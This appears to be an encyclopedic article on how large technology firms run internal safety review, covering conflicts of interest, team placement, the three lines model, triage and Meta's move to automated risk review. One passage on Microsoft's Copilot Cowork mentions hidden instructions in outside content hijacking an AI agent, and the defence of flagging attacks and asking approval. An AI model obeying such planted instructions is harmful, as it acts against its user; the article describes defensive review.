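# Internal safety review and its governance at large technology firms

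## What internal safety review is

Internal safety review is a company's own check of a product, feature or AI model for harm to users or others, before or after release. Large technology firms review things as different as a new button in a chat app and an AI model that might help someone make a weapon. The reviewers usually work for the company that profits from the release, and most disputes about internal review stem from that arrangement.

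### One feature's path through review

Suppose a social media company wants to let teenagers receive messages from people they have not added as friends. The idea begins with the product team, which builds the product and is judged mainly on growth and delivery. The team writes up what the option does, who gets it and how much they expect it to increase use.

The proposal then goes to reviewers. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) counts private messaging and anything open to children among the riskier features, so this one should get a close look. *Adding Community & Safety checks to new features* (2017), from the software-hosting company GitHub, illustrates such a review with questions its safety team asks. In its example, a user called Bob has sent a direct message to a user called Alice. If Alice has blocked Bob, what does he see, and might he retaliate once he works out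 that she blocked him? Can she report him without revealing that she did? Can an account send messages on the day it is opened? Can support staff see how many complaints Bob has already received?

With teenagers involved, reviewers would also ask about grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. They rate each risk by severity and by likelihood, which often differ (spam is very common but mostly mild, while the worst harms are rare), and then plan how to reduce the risks. The plan might include a warning before the teenager opens a stranger's message. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, shows minors a similar warning when they get a friend request from someone with whom they share no friends, according to *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel* (Spiegel, 2024), written answers that Snap's chief executive gave to the US Senate.

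Lawyers check the proposal against the law of each country where the company plans to offer it. In the UK, providers must carry out a further risk assessment before making any significant change to a service's design or operation, and must keep a record of it. Opening teenagers' inboxes to strangers would very likely count as such a change. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) lists grooming among the harms to assess. Ofcom can fine a company that breaks these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

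If the product team and the reviewers agree, the feature launches. If they don't, the question goes to executives. AI products at Google go to executives either way. According to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), executive reviewers look at the test results, the remaining risks and the safeguards before they make the launch decision. The board of directors sees summaries, and hears about individual features, such as a messaging option, mostly after something has gone badly wrong.

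Safety review continues after launch. *Embedding safety in internal policies and procedures*, guidance from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, suggests reviews at seven points, from the first business case to routine maintenance, and recommends that the executive team take part. Few features can get this much review. GitHub wrote its questions down as a checklist because its team could not review every code change by hand, and GitHub was much smaller than Meta, where *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) counts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year.

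### Four forms of review

Privacy and security review is the oldest of the four main forms. Security engineers have long checked software for vulnerabilities before release, and regulators later pushed companies to check for risks to personal data as well. Snap's pre-launch reviews go back to a 2014 privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Spiegel told the Senate that Snap later extended the reviews to cover safety.

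Trust and safety review looks for ways people could use a service to hurt each other, through harassment, fraud or sexual exploitation. It grew out of the teams that deal with abuse after it has happened. Meta calls much of this work "integrity". GitHub's team likened its reviews to application security reviews. In both, reviewers try to think like an attacker before an attack happens.

Responsible-AI review covers harms caused by an AI system's own behaviour, such as unfair treatment of some groups or decisions that nobody can explain. It took shape around 2018, when Google adopted its AI Principles. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies from 2018 onward, because most technology companies became active in the field then. In the early studies, the work often depended on individual enthusiasts, and some developers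 found biases by accident. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated jobs and established procedures.

The newest form is the testing of advanced AI models under a frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules on which model capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such rules, and twelve had done so by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the frameworks set capability thresholds. If tests suggest that a model could, for example, give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the developer has to add protections before going further. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Unlike the teenager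 with the messaging app, the victims in these scenarios may never have used the product.

The forms of review overlap. If the messaging option included AI-written replies, it would need at least three of the four. Snap and Meta have both added safety checks to what began as privacy review. This saves product teams from completing several sets of paperwork, but it is unclear whether a process built around personal data works well for spotting groomers.

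### Engagement, experiments and approvals

Engagement means how often and how long people use a service. Companies measure it with counts such as daily users, sessions and time spent, and those that rely on advertising generally earn more when these counts rise. Companies measure how a change affects engagement with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the changed version and analysts compare them with everyone else. A guardrail metric is a measure that the change must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if it improves other measures. For example, the messaging option might increase sessions but still fail because reports of unwanted contact rose past the limit.

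Guardrails can also block safety changes that would reduce engagement. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, testified about an example in August 2026, when four US states took Meta to trial over harm to young users. Instagram's "Take a Break" feature reminded users to pause after a long session, but they had to switch it on themselves. Volichenko found that roughly two in every 1,000 teenage users took up the features meant to limit excessive use, as Stanciuc reported in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (2026). Somebody proposed turning the reminder on by default, but the company refused because it expected core metrics to fall. If they had fallen, he said, several levels of managers would have had to explain the drop to their own superiors.

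Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, objected in court to the emphasis on the low usage numbers, according to ABC13 Houston's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). A settlement then cut the trial short, so no jury weighed Volichenko's account. If that account is right, Meta gave priority to protecting engagement in that decision and required evidence that the safety feature would not harm it.

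The remaining terms concern who decides. Triage is sorting proposed changes by risk to decide which get a light check and which get a full review. A sign-off is the recorded approval that a launch needs from a named person or group. A veto lets a reviewer stop a launch rather than only advise against it. An override is a senior person's decision to go ahead against a reviewer's advice or refusal. Snap says publicly that it does not launch products that fail its reviews, which would be close to a veto. How much this claim means in practice depends on who decides what counts as failing and whether a senior executive can change that decision.

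### The conflict of interest

The central difficulty is that the firm pays the reviewer and loses income from any delay, while the harms the reviewer looks for fall mostly on other people. If the messaging option launches a month late, the firm can measure the lost usage, but not how many teenagers avoided being approached by strangers as a result. TSPA calls this a basic problem in measuring preventive work, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

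Snap told the Senate that in 2023 it took in about $437 million from users under 18 and spent about $135 million on trust and safety for users of all ages. The safety spending was about 3% of the company's revenue, and it had fallen from $164 million the year before. These figures show that minors are a real source of income, so a feature that protects them by keeping them away can reduce revenue. They don't show that Snap spent too little on safety, because nobody has a formula for the right amount.

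More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often fail to give responsible-AI work priority over other AI development. Many report pushback from leadership when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so this criticism doesn't come only from outside the industry. But most of the studies rest on interviews, typically with a couple of dozen practitioners, who may well think their own work deserves more money. The studies are good evidence that the pressure is common, but much weaker evidence of how often it changed what a company released.

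There is still a serious case for leaving safety review to insiders. They know the product best, they can see experiments that no outsider sees, and they can act before anyone gets hurt, while courts and journalists mostly get involved afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper in favour of outside audits, disputes part of this case. It argues that AI developers have a limited ability to anticipate the external risks of their own systems, regardless of their incentives. The paper seems right on this point. An engineer who knows how the inbox works, for example, may know very little about how groomers operate.

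The firm also sometimes pays for its failures. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). In October, a judge ordered it to pay New Mexico another $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users (Associated Press, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). Boards have to take such sums seriously, but each year's share of the settlement is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The penalties also come late. The New Mexico case centred on data that an outside personality quiz harvested from roughly 87 million profiles and that was then bought by Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included a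 2016 presidential campaign. A product manager with a target to meet this quarter has little reason to think about a judgment ten years away.

Practitioners use the threat of legal and reputational damage to win their managers' support, and Deng and colleagues describe regulation as a powerful lever. They also cite a warning from several studies that companies that conduct reviews to protect their image tend to focus on what affects it. The argument from self-interest therefore works best for harms that someone can trace to the company and that a law makes expensive, and it does little for harms spread thinly over millions of users.

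### Kinds of evidence

Most of what outsiders know about internal review comes from people with a stake in it, so each case below is labeled by type of evidence.

Company documents are internal messages, presentations and test results that became public through a leak or a lawsuit. They are the best evidence of what somebody at the company knew on a given date. But whoever released them chose which ones to release, and a memo from one worried researcher doesn't show what the company decided.

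Witnesses who testify under oath, as Volichenko did, risk punishment if they lie. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, also testified, telling the same jury that the company consistently put profits above safety, as Ortutay reported in *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (2026). Meta rejected the states' claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety. A witness under oath may still have seen only part of what happened, and how far to trust insiders is a separate question. Stanciuc's account of Volichenko's testimony relies on other reporters who covered the trial, so a transcript would be a better source.

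Allegations in a legal brief are one side's argument, even when they quote real documents. The states alleged that Meta deliberately designed features to addict children. That remains an allegation because the case ended in a settlement, and the size of the payment doesn't change this.

Unnamed sources can reveal things that nobody would say openly, but readers cannot judge who is speaking or why. TechRound summarised a report by the US broadcaster NPR in which former Meta employees, some of them unnamed, worried that faster reviews would let more harm through. One who gave his name, Zvika Krieger, had led the company's responsible innovation work until 2022. Readers can more easily assess a named critic, though Krieger had left some years before the report.

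Court findings carry the most weight, but only on the questions the court considered. A New Mexico jury found that Facebook violated consumer law more than 43 million times, but also that the state had not proved its claim that the company lied about removing harmful content, as Schuettler reported in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026). Meta disagreed with the verdict. An earlier jury in the state found that Meta concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and awarded $375 million, according to Fortune (2026). Both verdicts concern what the company told the public, not whether its reviewers did their job. Findings can also be overturned on appeal, and Meta has appealed a Los Angeles verdict on social media addiction, as Associated Press reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*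 (2026).

Company statements, such as blog posts, published principles and replies to the press, are usually reliable about the official procedure and are often the only source for it. They can hardly show whether staff follow that procedure when a launch is late. Written answers to a Senate committee deserve somewhat more trust than a blog post, since a false figure in them could have legal consequences.

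## Setting up the review team: independence, staff and reporting lines

A company that wants its launches reviewed must first decide which part of the organisation the reviewers will belong to and who they will report to. Reviewers who work close to a product understand it better, but they depend more on the people who want to ship it.

### Four places to put the reviewers

In the earlier example of the option that lets strangers message teenagers, a reviewer inside the product team hears about the feature while it is still a sketch, can read the code and knows which engineer to ask. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) report in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that ethics staff at technology companies could shape a product during early design, but met resistance when their advice threatened a launch date. Product managers also controlled the time and money that ethics staff needed. The drawback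 of putting a reviewer inside the team is that the reviewer's boss wants the feature released, and the reviewer has nobody else to ask for time or money.

A central safety group has its own manager and serves many products. It can employ a specialist in grooming, whom a single product team could hardly justify hiring, but it only learns about a feature if somebody tells it. One director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that small teams could not keep auditing every product. In the least developed arrangement that TSPA describes, safety work depends on personal relationships between staff in different parts of the company. The most developed arrangement combines safety staff dedicated to each major product with an executive who sponsors safety across the company.

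Reviewers who report to the chief lawyer or the head of compliance don't answer to anyone with a growth target, and product managers take legal risk seriously. However, a company lawyer's client is the company, so a feature that makes many teenagers slightly unhappier without breaking any law may get little attention. The reviewers also end up further from the engineers. In 2026, Google began moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of its AI lab, Google DeepMind, and into global affairs, the department that handles legal and government matters. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, describes fears that the team will lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats. The worry about access seems better founded than the one about independence. The move's effect on independence is mixed, since the team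 leaves the people who build the models but joins the people who defend the company in public.

A team that reports to the board of directors has the most independence, because the directors can replace the chief executive. But most directors work part-time, and a question about a product detail, such as how an inbox works, can't wait for their next meeting. Reporting to the board therefore suits people who audit the review process much better than it suits the reviewers themselves.

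### The three lines model

Many companies combine these placements in the three lines model, which divides the work of managing risk among three groups. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how these groups would work at a technology firm.

The first line is the people who build and run the product. They are responsible for its risks as well as its success. For the messaging option, the product manager would have to identify how groomers might use it, reduce those risks, follow the law and report the risks that remain. Above the product manager, a single executive, such as the chief technology officer, is responsible, because splitting responsibility between several executives tends to dilute it.

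The second line consists of specialists, such as risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff, who help the product team and also check on it. They write the procedures, supply expertise that the product team lacks and challenge risk ratings that look too low. A chief risk officer is accountable for the whole process.

The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and reports directly to the board. Its auditors might take fifty finished reviews and check whether the risk ratings made sense and whether the promised safeguards exist, but they would not normally decide whether the messaging option is safe. The head of internal audit tells the directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's report to them on the size of the risks.

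Schuett advises against treating trust and safety or responsible-AI teams as part of the second line, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. He prefers to widen the duties of the existing risk department. This advice suits a firm like Meta badly, because its integrity staff have spent years studying abuse, while risk departments at big technology companies, as Schuett notes, deal mostly with lawsuits and reputation. Reviewers with a veto are also hard to fit into the model. Schuett counts lawyers as second line only if they advise without deciding. By the same logic, a team that can stop a launch shares responsibility for it, so someone else should check that team's work.

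In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the three lines of defence model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, Schuett found no mention of it in the big technology companies' public documents. The companies had internal audit departments, but these often neglected the harm that AI could do to society.

### The argument over internal audit

A year later, Schuett (2023) made a fuller case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He found no public sign that the leading AI developers had such a team. He argues that they need one because the people who test a model during training are often the people who build it, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. Safety frameworks create a similar problem. A developer that promises to pause when its safeguards are inadequate will lose a lot of money by pausing,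 so its staff have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, read documents and interview staff to check whether the company is keeping its promise or only completing the paperwork.

Internal auditors would also give directors a source of information besides the executives. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because members felt he had withheld important information from them. He soon returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Schuett admits that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed anything in that case.

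He also concedes several problems with audits. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4, and an audit that found flaws in this work might have added weeks or months. Executives often find informal ways to influence nominally independent auditors. And few people know both auditing and AI.

Critics of the model say it adds paperwork and blurs responsibility. Schuett quotes their summary: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A product manager may assume the safety specialists will catch the grooming problem, while the specialists assume the auditors will notice if they miss it. The specialists may also not realise that they see only what the product team chooses to show them. Schuett replies that the model can also close gaps, because it forces a company to write down who is responsible for each risk.

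Neither side has much evidence. Schuett found no good study of whether the three lines reduce risk. For internal audit alone, he cites a survey of 37 audit heads at multinationals in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units. The survey was small and measured only perceptions. Still, his argument is convincing where a company has made specific, checkable public promises, as AI developers have in their safety frameworks. It is weaker for thousands of small changes to an app, because an audit would usually happen long after the launch.

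A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), addresses practical questions that Schuett left open. These include how much secret technical information auditors need, and whether to hire them in-house or bring in outsiders, who may be more independent but raise greater security concerns.

### What interviews with reviewers found

Researchers began interviewing ethics staff when many companies were still working out what the job was. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, most of them team leaders, at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Many struggled to say where their work belonged among the lawyers, researchers, content moderators and product designers. It was also unclear whether they should report to a technology chief or to someone who deals with the outside world, such as the chief executive or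 the top lawyer. One interviewee said that ethics work can save a company a lot of money, though it never brings any in.

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked alone on responsible AI, and eleven did it in their own time on top of their official job. Some had left their employers within a year. At a workshop the researchers ran afterwards, several groups asked for the power to veto AI systems without being overruled.

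Ali and colleagues conducted their 25 interviews a little later, when more companies had dedicated teams. These teams generally had no authority to demand changes before a launch, so their members relied on persuasion and personal contacts. Frequent reorganisations kept breaking those contacts. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected that he would have to raise the alarm and saw no protection for anyone who did. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. It is hard to say whether those who declined had better or worse experiences than those interviewed.

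These studies are now partly out of date, as dedicated roles have become more common. The review by Deng and colleagues describes one researcher who returned to the same 26 practitioners after three years and found that they felt AI ethics had become more important. But recent studies in the review report large staffing gaps between responsible AI and ordinary development. User-facing and policy jobs are often insecure, and many people burn out because they take on work beyond their role. Start-ups do worse than large firms.

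More staff may not be enough. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers observed meetings at one technology organisation during 2023, hoping to improve its templates and checklists for responsible AI (RAI). They concluded that the bigger problem was that staff felt disconnected from the process and resisted it. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults), also found that resources and competing priorities affected how well the testing worked.

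### Teams that companies closed or merged

Facebook dissolved its Civic Integrity team, which worked on election interference and political misinformation, in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team who later leaked thousands of internal documents, said in a television interview that this was when she lost trust in the company. Facebook replied that it had merged the team into a larger integrity group, not disbanded it, so that the methods developed for elections could help in other areas, such as health.

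Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. According to news reports based on staff accounts and a recorded meeting, it had shrunk from about 30 people to seven the previous autumn, and a vice president had told staff that top executives wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules.

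OpenAI's Superalignment team, set up to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, lasted less than a year. The company had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing resources. In May 2024 both the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. The company said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Salib (2024), a law professor, concludes in the opinion piece *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the company had probably abandoned safety for profit. Leike's account supports the narrower conclusion that OpenAI did not give the team what he thought it needed.

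OpenAI reorganised again in 2026. In July its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, calls his exit the latest of many safety departures. The next month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, describes the reported change as part of a restructuring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

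Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI all told critics that safety work would continue elsewhere in the company. This may be true, and reviewers inside a product or research group can know more and act earlier. But a merged team loses its manager and often its budget, and its members may have to rebuild their contacts across the company. A useful test of the companies' claim is whether, a year later, anyone still has the old team's tasks as their main job.

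### Staff and purpose at Meta

Documents from lawsuits against Meta show that in 2019 David Ginsberg, a Meta executive, asked Mark Zuckerberg for 24 engineers, researchers and other staff to work on teenagers' addiction to Facebook and Instagram and other "problematic use". The company had about 45,000 employees at the time. Ginsberg wrote that Instagram had a "deficit" of people on the issue. Susan Li, then a finance executive and now chief financial officer, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, refused the funding.

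Two years later Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, asked for 45 people to work on teenagers' wellbeing, then cut the request to 32 when he got no answer. Li indicated that the company probably wouldn't fund that either. Clegg had made his case partly in terms of the company's image, arguing that the staff were needed "to stand behind our external narrative of well-being on our apps".

These details come from Daily Citizen's *Zuckerberg Implicated in Meta's Failures to Protect Children*, in which a Christian advocacy group summarises *New York Times* reporting on the court documents. Meta has said that the states' lawsuits rely on selective quotes and cherry-picked documents. The two refusals show that the head of the product under review helped decide whether to pay for more reviewers. But finance executives turn down many requests, and the refusals don't show how many people worked on the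 problem elsewhere in the company.

George Volichenko testified that when he raised the low use of Instagram's safety tools with his manager, the manager told him not to worry because "the team exists partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* takes the remark from Bloomberg's coverage of the trial. Volichenko added that the team had limited freedom to build and launch features that would help teenagers.

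This account relies on Volichenko's memory of what one manager said, and "partially" leaves room for other purposes. Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. Still, a team created as legal protection has little need for tools that people use, because the company can point to the tools in court whether or not anyone uses them. Volichenko's account would explain why low usage bothered him more than it bothered his manager.

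### Telling a working team from a nominal one

Headcount is the easiest staffing figure to find, but it can easily mislead. Ninety reviewers may be plenty for one AI lab but far too few for a company with as many launches as Meta. The number of reviewers per launch would be more informative, as would the change in headcount since last year, provided the company hasn't started counting content moderators as reviewers.

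Outsiders can often learn the rank of the team's head from a company announcement or job advertisement. It matters whether that person attends the meetings where launches are decided or sends advice through two layers of management. The budget is harder to trace. At Meta, outsiders learned who had refused funding only through lawsuits. A company that wants its claims about the team to be believed could publish who sets the team's budget and require a board vote to close the team.

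TSPA suggests other signs of a mature set-up, including mandatory reviews that leave a record for auditors, an executive accountable for safety and regular measurement of results. Companies can adopt most of these formally without changing much in practice, so it also helps to ask for examples of launches that the team delayed or altered. If a company cannot name any from the past few years, even in confidence to an auditor, its reviewers probably have little influence.

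## Choosing which changes are reviewed, and how closely

A company with as many launches as Meta can give most changes only a light check, and it uses triage to choose which ones to review more closely. A harmful change that gets only a light check may never reach anyone trained to recognise it, however good the full reviews are.

### Questionnaires, tiers and triggers

Triage begins when the product team describes its change, usually in a questionnaire. The best questions are factual. "How risky is this?" works much less well, because the person answering usually wants to launch. For the option that lets strangers message teenagers, the questionnaire might cover whether an adult can start a conversation with someone under 18, whether the feature stores a new kind of data, and whether it uses AI in a way that no earlier feature did.

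The answers determine the change's tier. In a simple scheme, a new button colour only has to be recorded. A feature with familiar risks has to meet standard requirements, such as deleting stored data after a set time. A feature with serious or unfamiliar risks goes to specialists.

Some answers about users' age, sensitive data or new kinds of AI use trigger closer review, whatever else is on the form. Google (2025) told the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, that it requires additional testing and safeguards before it releases a product to under-18s. Microsoft fully reviewed Copilot Health, which combines people's health questions with their medical records and readings from wearable devices, because health information is so sensitive. Microsoft also fully reviewed Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage calendars, because it acts for its user, according to the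 company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

Triggers send some harmless changes to review. A change that made text larger for teenagers, for example, would set off an age trigger and waste a specialist's afternoon. But a product manager can't persuade a reviewer to ignore a trigger, which probably justifies some unnecessary reviews.

Companies also have to decide who classifies a change. The product team gains most from a low rating, while reviewers depend on what the team tells them. Fixed rules leave less room for bias, but they don't cover risks that nobody foresaw when writing them.

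### Google's precedents

According to *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary from Google, any team can ask for a review, and reviewers also look through upcoming research papers and product ideas themselves. This search is valuable because a team that sees no problem won't ask for advice.

The reviewers work out which of Google's AI Principles apply, then analyse the scale and scope of the possible benefits and harms. They consult internal specialists, for example in privacy or fairness, and apply precedents from earlier cases, such as Google's approach to facial recognition. They may recommend technical tests or bring in outside advisers, and they suggest ways to reduce the harm. They then decide whether Google should pursue the project. If several products might be affected, a council of senior executives decides instead. Each decision can become a precedent.

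Precedents save time and make it harder to treat two similar projects differently. They seem best suited to a small number of important decisions, since someone has to judge whether each new case resembles an old one. The summary gives no case counts, so outsiders can't tell from it how often Google rejected a project. It may also be out of date, because Google's 2025 progress report describes executives making launch decisions based on test results.

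### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses

Microsoft relies more on rules. Employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software sends them the requirements that fit the product's risk level. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to make sure the assessments suit the product. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases through this process between July 2025 and June 2026.

A stricter process, Sensitive Uses, applies when the foreseeable use or misuse of an AI product could have grave effects on people. Microsoft has three criteria:

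- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that prioritises access to healthcare
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in a factory
- restriction of human rights, as with cameras in public spaces that could limit freedom of assembly

The product team then works with the Office of Responsible AI to identify risks, test for them and add safeguards. Assessment teams check the results before release. For Copilot Health, one concern was that users leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when they have calf pain. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, had more than 250 clinicians and members of the public evaluate it, and first released it to selected American adults. For Copilot Cowork, reviewers worried that hidden instructions in outside content could hijack the agent. The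 agent now flags suspected attacks and asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission.

The Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases in the same twelve months, almost a quarter of the 1,900 or so since 2019. More than 30% concerned agents or similar tools, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. These figures count submissions, so they don't show how many products Microsoft delayed, changed or refused. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports Microsoft's claim that it declined to build some applications, but the claim is hard to assess without a number.

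Fixed criteria can lag behind the technology. In 2025 Microsoft started a separate programme to give early guidance on capabilities that its formal policies may not yet cover, such as an AI's ability to remember earlier conversations.

### Meta's move to automated review

Until 2025, Meta's product teams needed approval from risk assessors before releasing an update to billions of users, and humans did almost all of the assessing. In March 2025, Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was "empowering product teams".

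Two months later, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described internal documents NPR had obtained. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then verify for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default, and the product team would decide whether a project got human review.

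Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", kept human experts for new and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. Yet the documents showed that it was considering automation for youth risk, AI safety and integrity. Both could be true, since some changes that affect teenagers are harmless. The dispute is about which decisions count as low-risk, which Meta's reply did not specify. Decisions for the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

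Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He saw room for automation but thought quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, argued that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, because people can only do so much, but that people must also check the system.

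In a conversation hosted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" by NPR. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. According to Sherman, people write rules in advance and software applies them, so a new product might go through a fixed set of data deletion rules. A person takes over if the software flags an issue or the rules don't cover the case.

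Sherman's reply disputes less of NPR's account than it seems to. He confirmed parts of it, and said the process would start in areas that include youth protection. His main disagreement is about what counts as a human decision. He counts a result as one if people wrote the rule, even when nobody looks at the particular product. That is reasonable for a deletion deadline but much less convincing for grooming, because whether a feature helps groomers depends on details that a general rule will often miss.

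The three companies might treat the teenage messaging option differently if it included AI-written replies. Google's reviewers would look for a similar earlier case. Under Microsoft's criteria, the option would probably go to full review, since psychological injury is foreseeable. Under the process described in NPR's documents, Meta's product team could get a list of requirements immediately and might launch the feature without a specialist in grooming seeing it. Meta would presumably answer that human reviewers handle features this risky.

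In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) object to having AI review Meta's product changes. They argue that AI reproduces patterns from its training data, so a model trained on Meta's past reviews would approve whatever Meta used to approve and overlook new risks. They also doubt that it could judge the social setting in which people use a product. They want regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them.

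Their claim that AI cannot identify new risks is too strong. Google, for example, trains AI agents to find weaknesses in other AI systems. And if Meta's software applies written rules, as Sherman says, it need not learn from old approvals, though the rules will cover only harms that the people who wrote them thought of. EPIC's article also shows that human review can fail. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved a document that allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". More human reviewers would not obviously have helped, because the people who signed off apparently found the risk acceptable.

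### Results since the change

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relays *New York Times* reporting. AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high or novel risks. In a memo to staff, Protti said that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* notes that the published parts of the memo mention automation, not AI, and finds it plausible that Meta had grown chaotically and had simply improved its processes.

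By March 2026, Protti was describing a system in which AI usually does a first pass and experts double-check it. AI also fills in parts of the intake forms and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing code. Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which is close to what NPR reported ten months earlier. He writes that the results are clear but gives no error rate or count of harmful changes that got through before or after the switch.

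Meta has disclosed more about content moderation, where AI systems decide which posts to remove. It says that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees dispute this account and say the systems often misread nuance. Critics can test even a disputed figure, but Meta does not appear to have published one for Risk Review.

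Meta had more changes to triage just after it had cut its risk staff. Internal documents obtained by Reuters show that code changes at the company rose 220% in a year, while new or updated features that reached users rose 36%, according to InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the investigation. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose 40%, but the documents attribute some of the damage to uncontrolled AI agents, so the increase isn't evidence that Risk Review failed.

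### A worked example

Suppose a company makes 20,000 changes a year, of which 100 would do serious harm. An automated system clears 18,000 of the changes (90%), and people review the other 2,000. The miss rate is the share of the 100 harmful changes that the system clears.

Suppose also that the reviewers have 60,000 hours a year. Before automation, they spent three hours on each change and caught 60 of the 100 harmful ones, so 40 reached users. Automation frees 54,000 hours. If the company keeps all its reviewers, they can spend 30 hours on each remaining change. Suppose they catch 90% of the harmful changes they see with that much time. If the company cuts the freed hours instead, the reviewers still have three hours per change and catch 60%.

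| Miss rate (invented) | Harmful changes the system clears | Total reaching users if the company keeps its reviewers | Total reaching users if it cuts the freed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | about 11 | about 41 |
| 10% | 10 | 19 | 46 |
| 20% | 20 | 28 | 52 |
| 50% | 50 | 55 | 70 |
| 90% | 90 | 91 | 94 |

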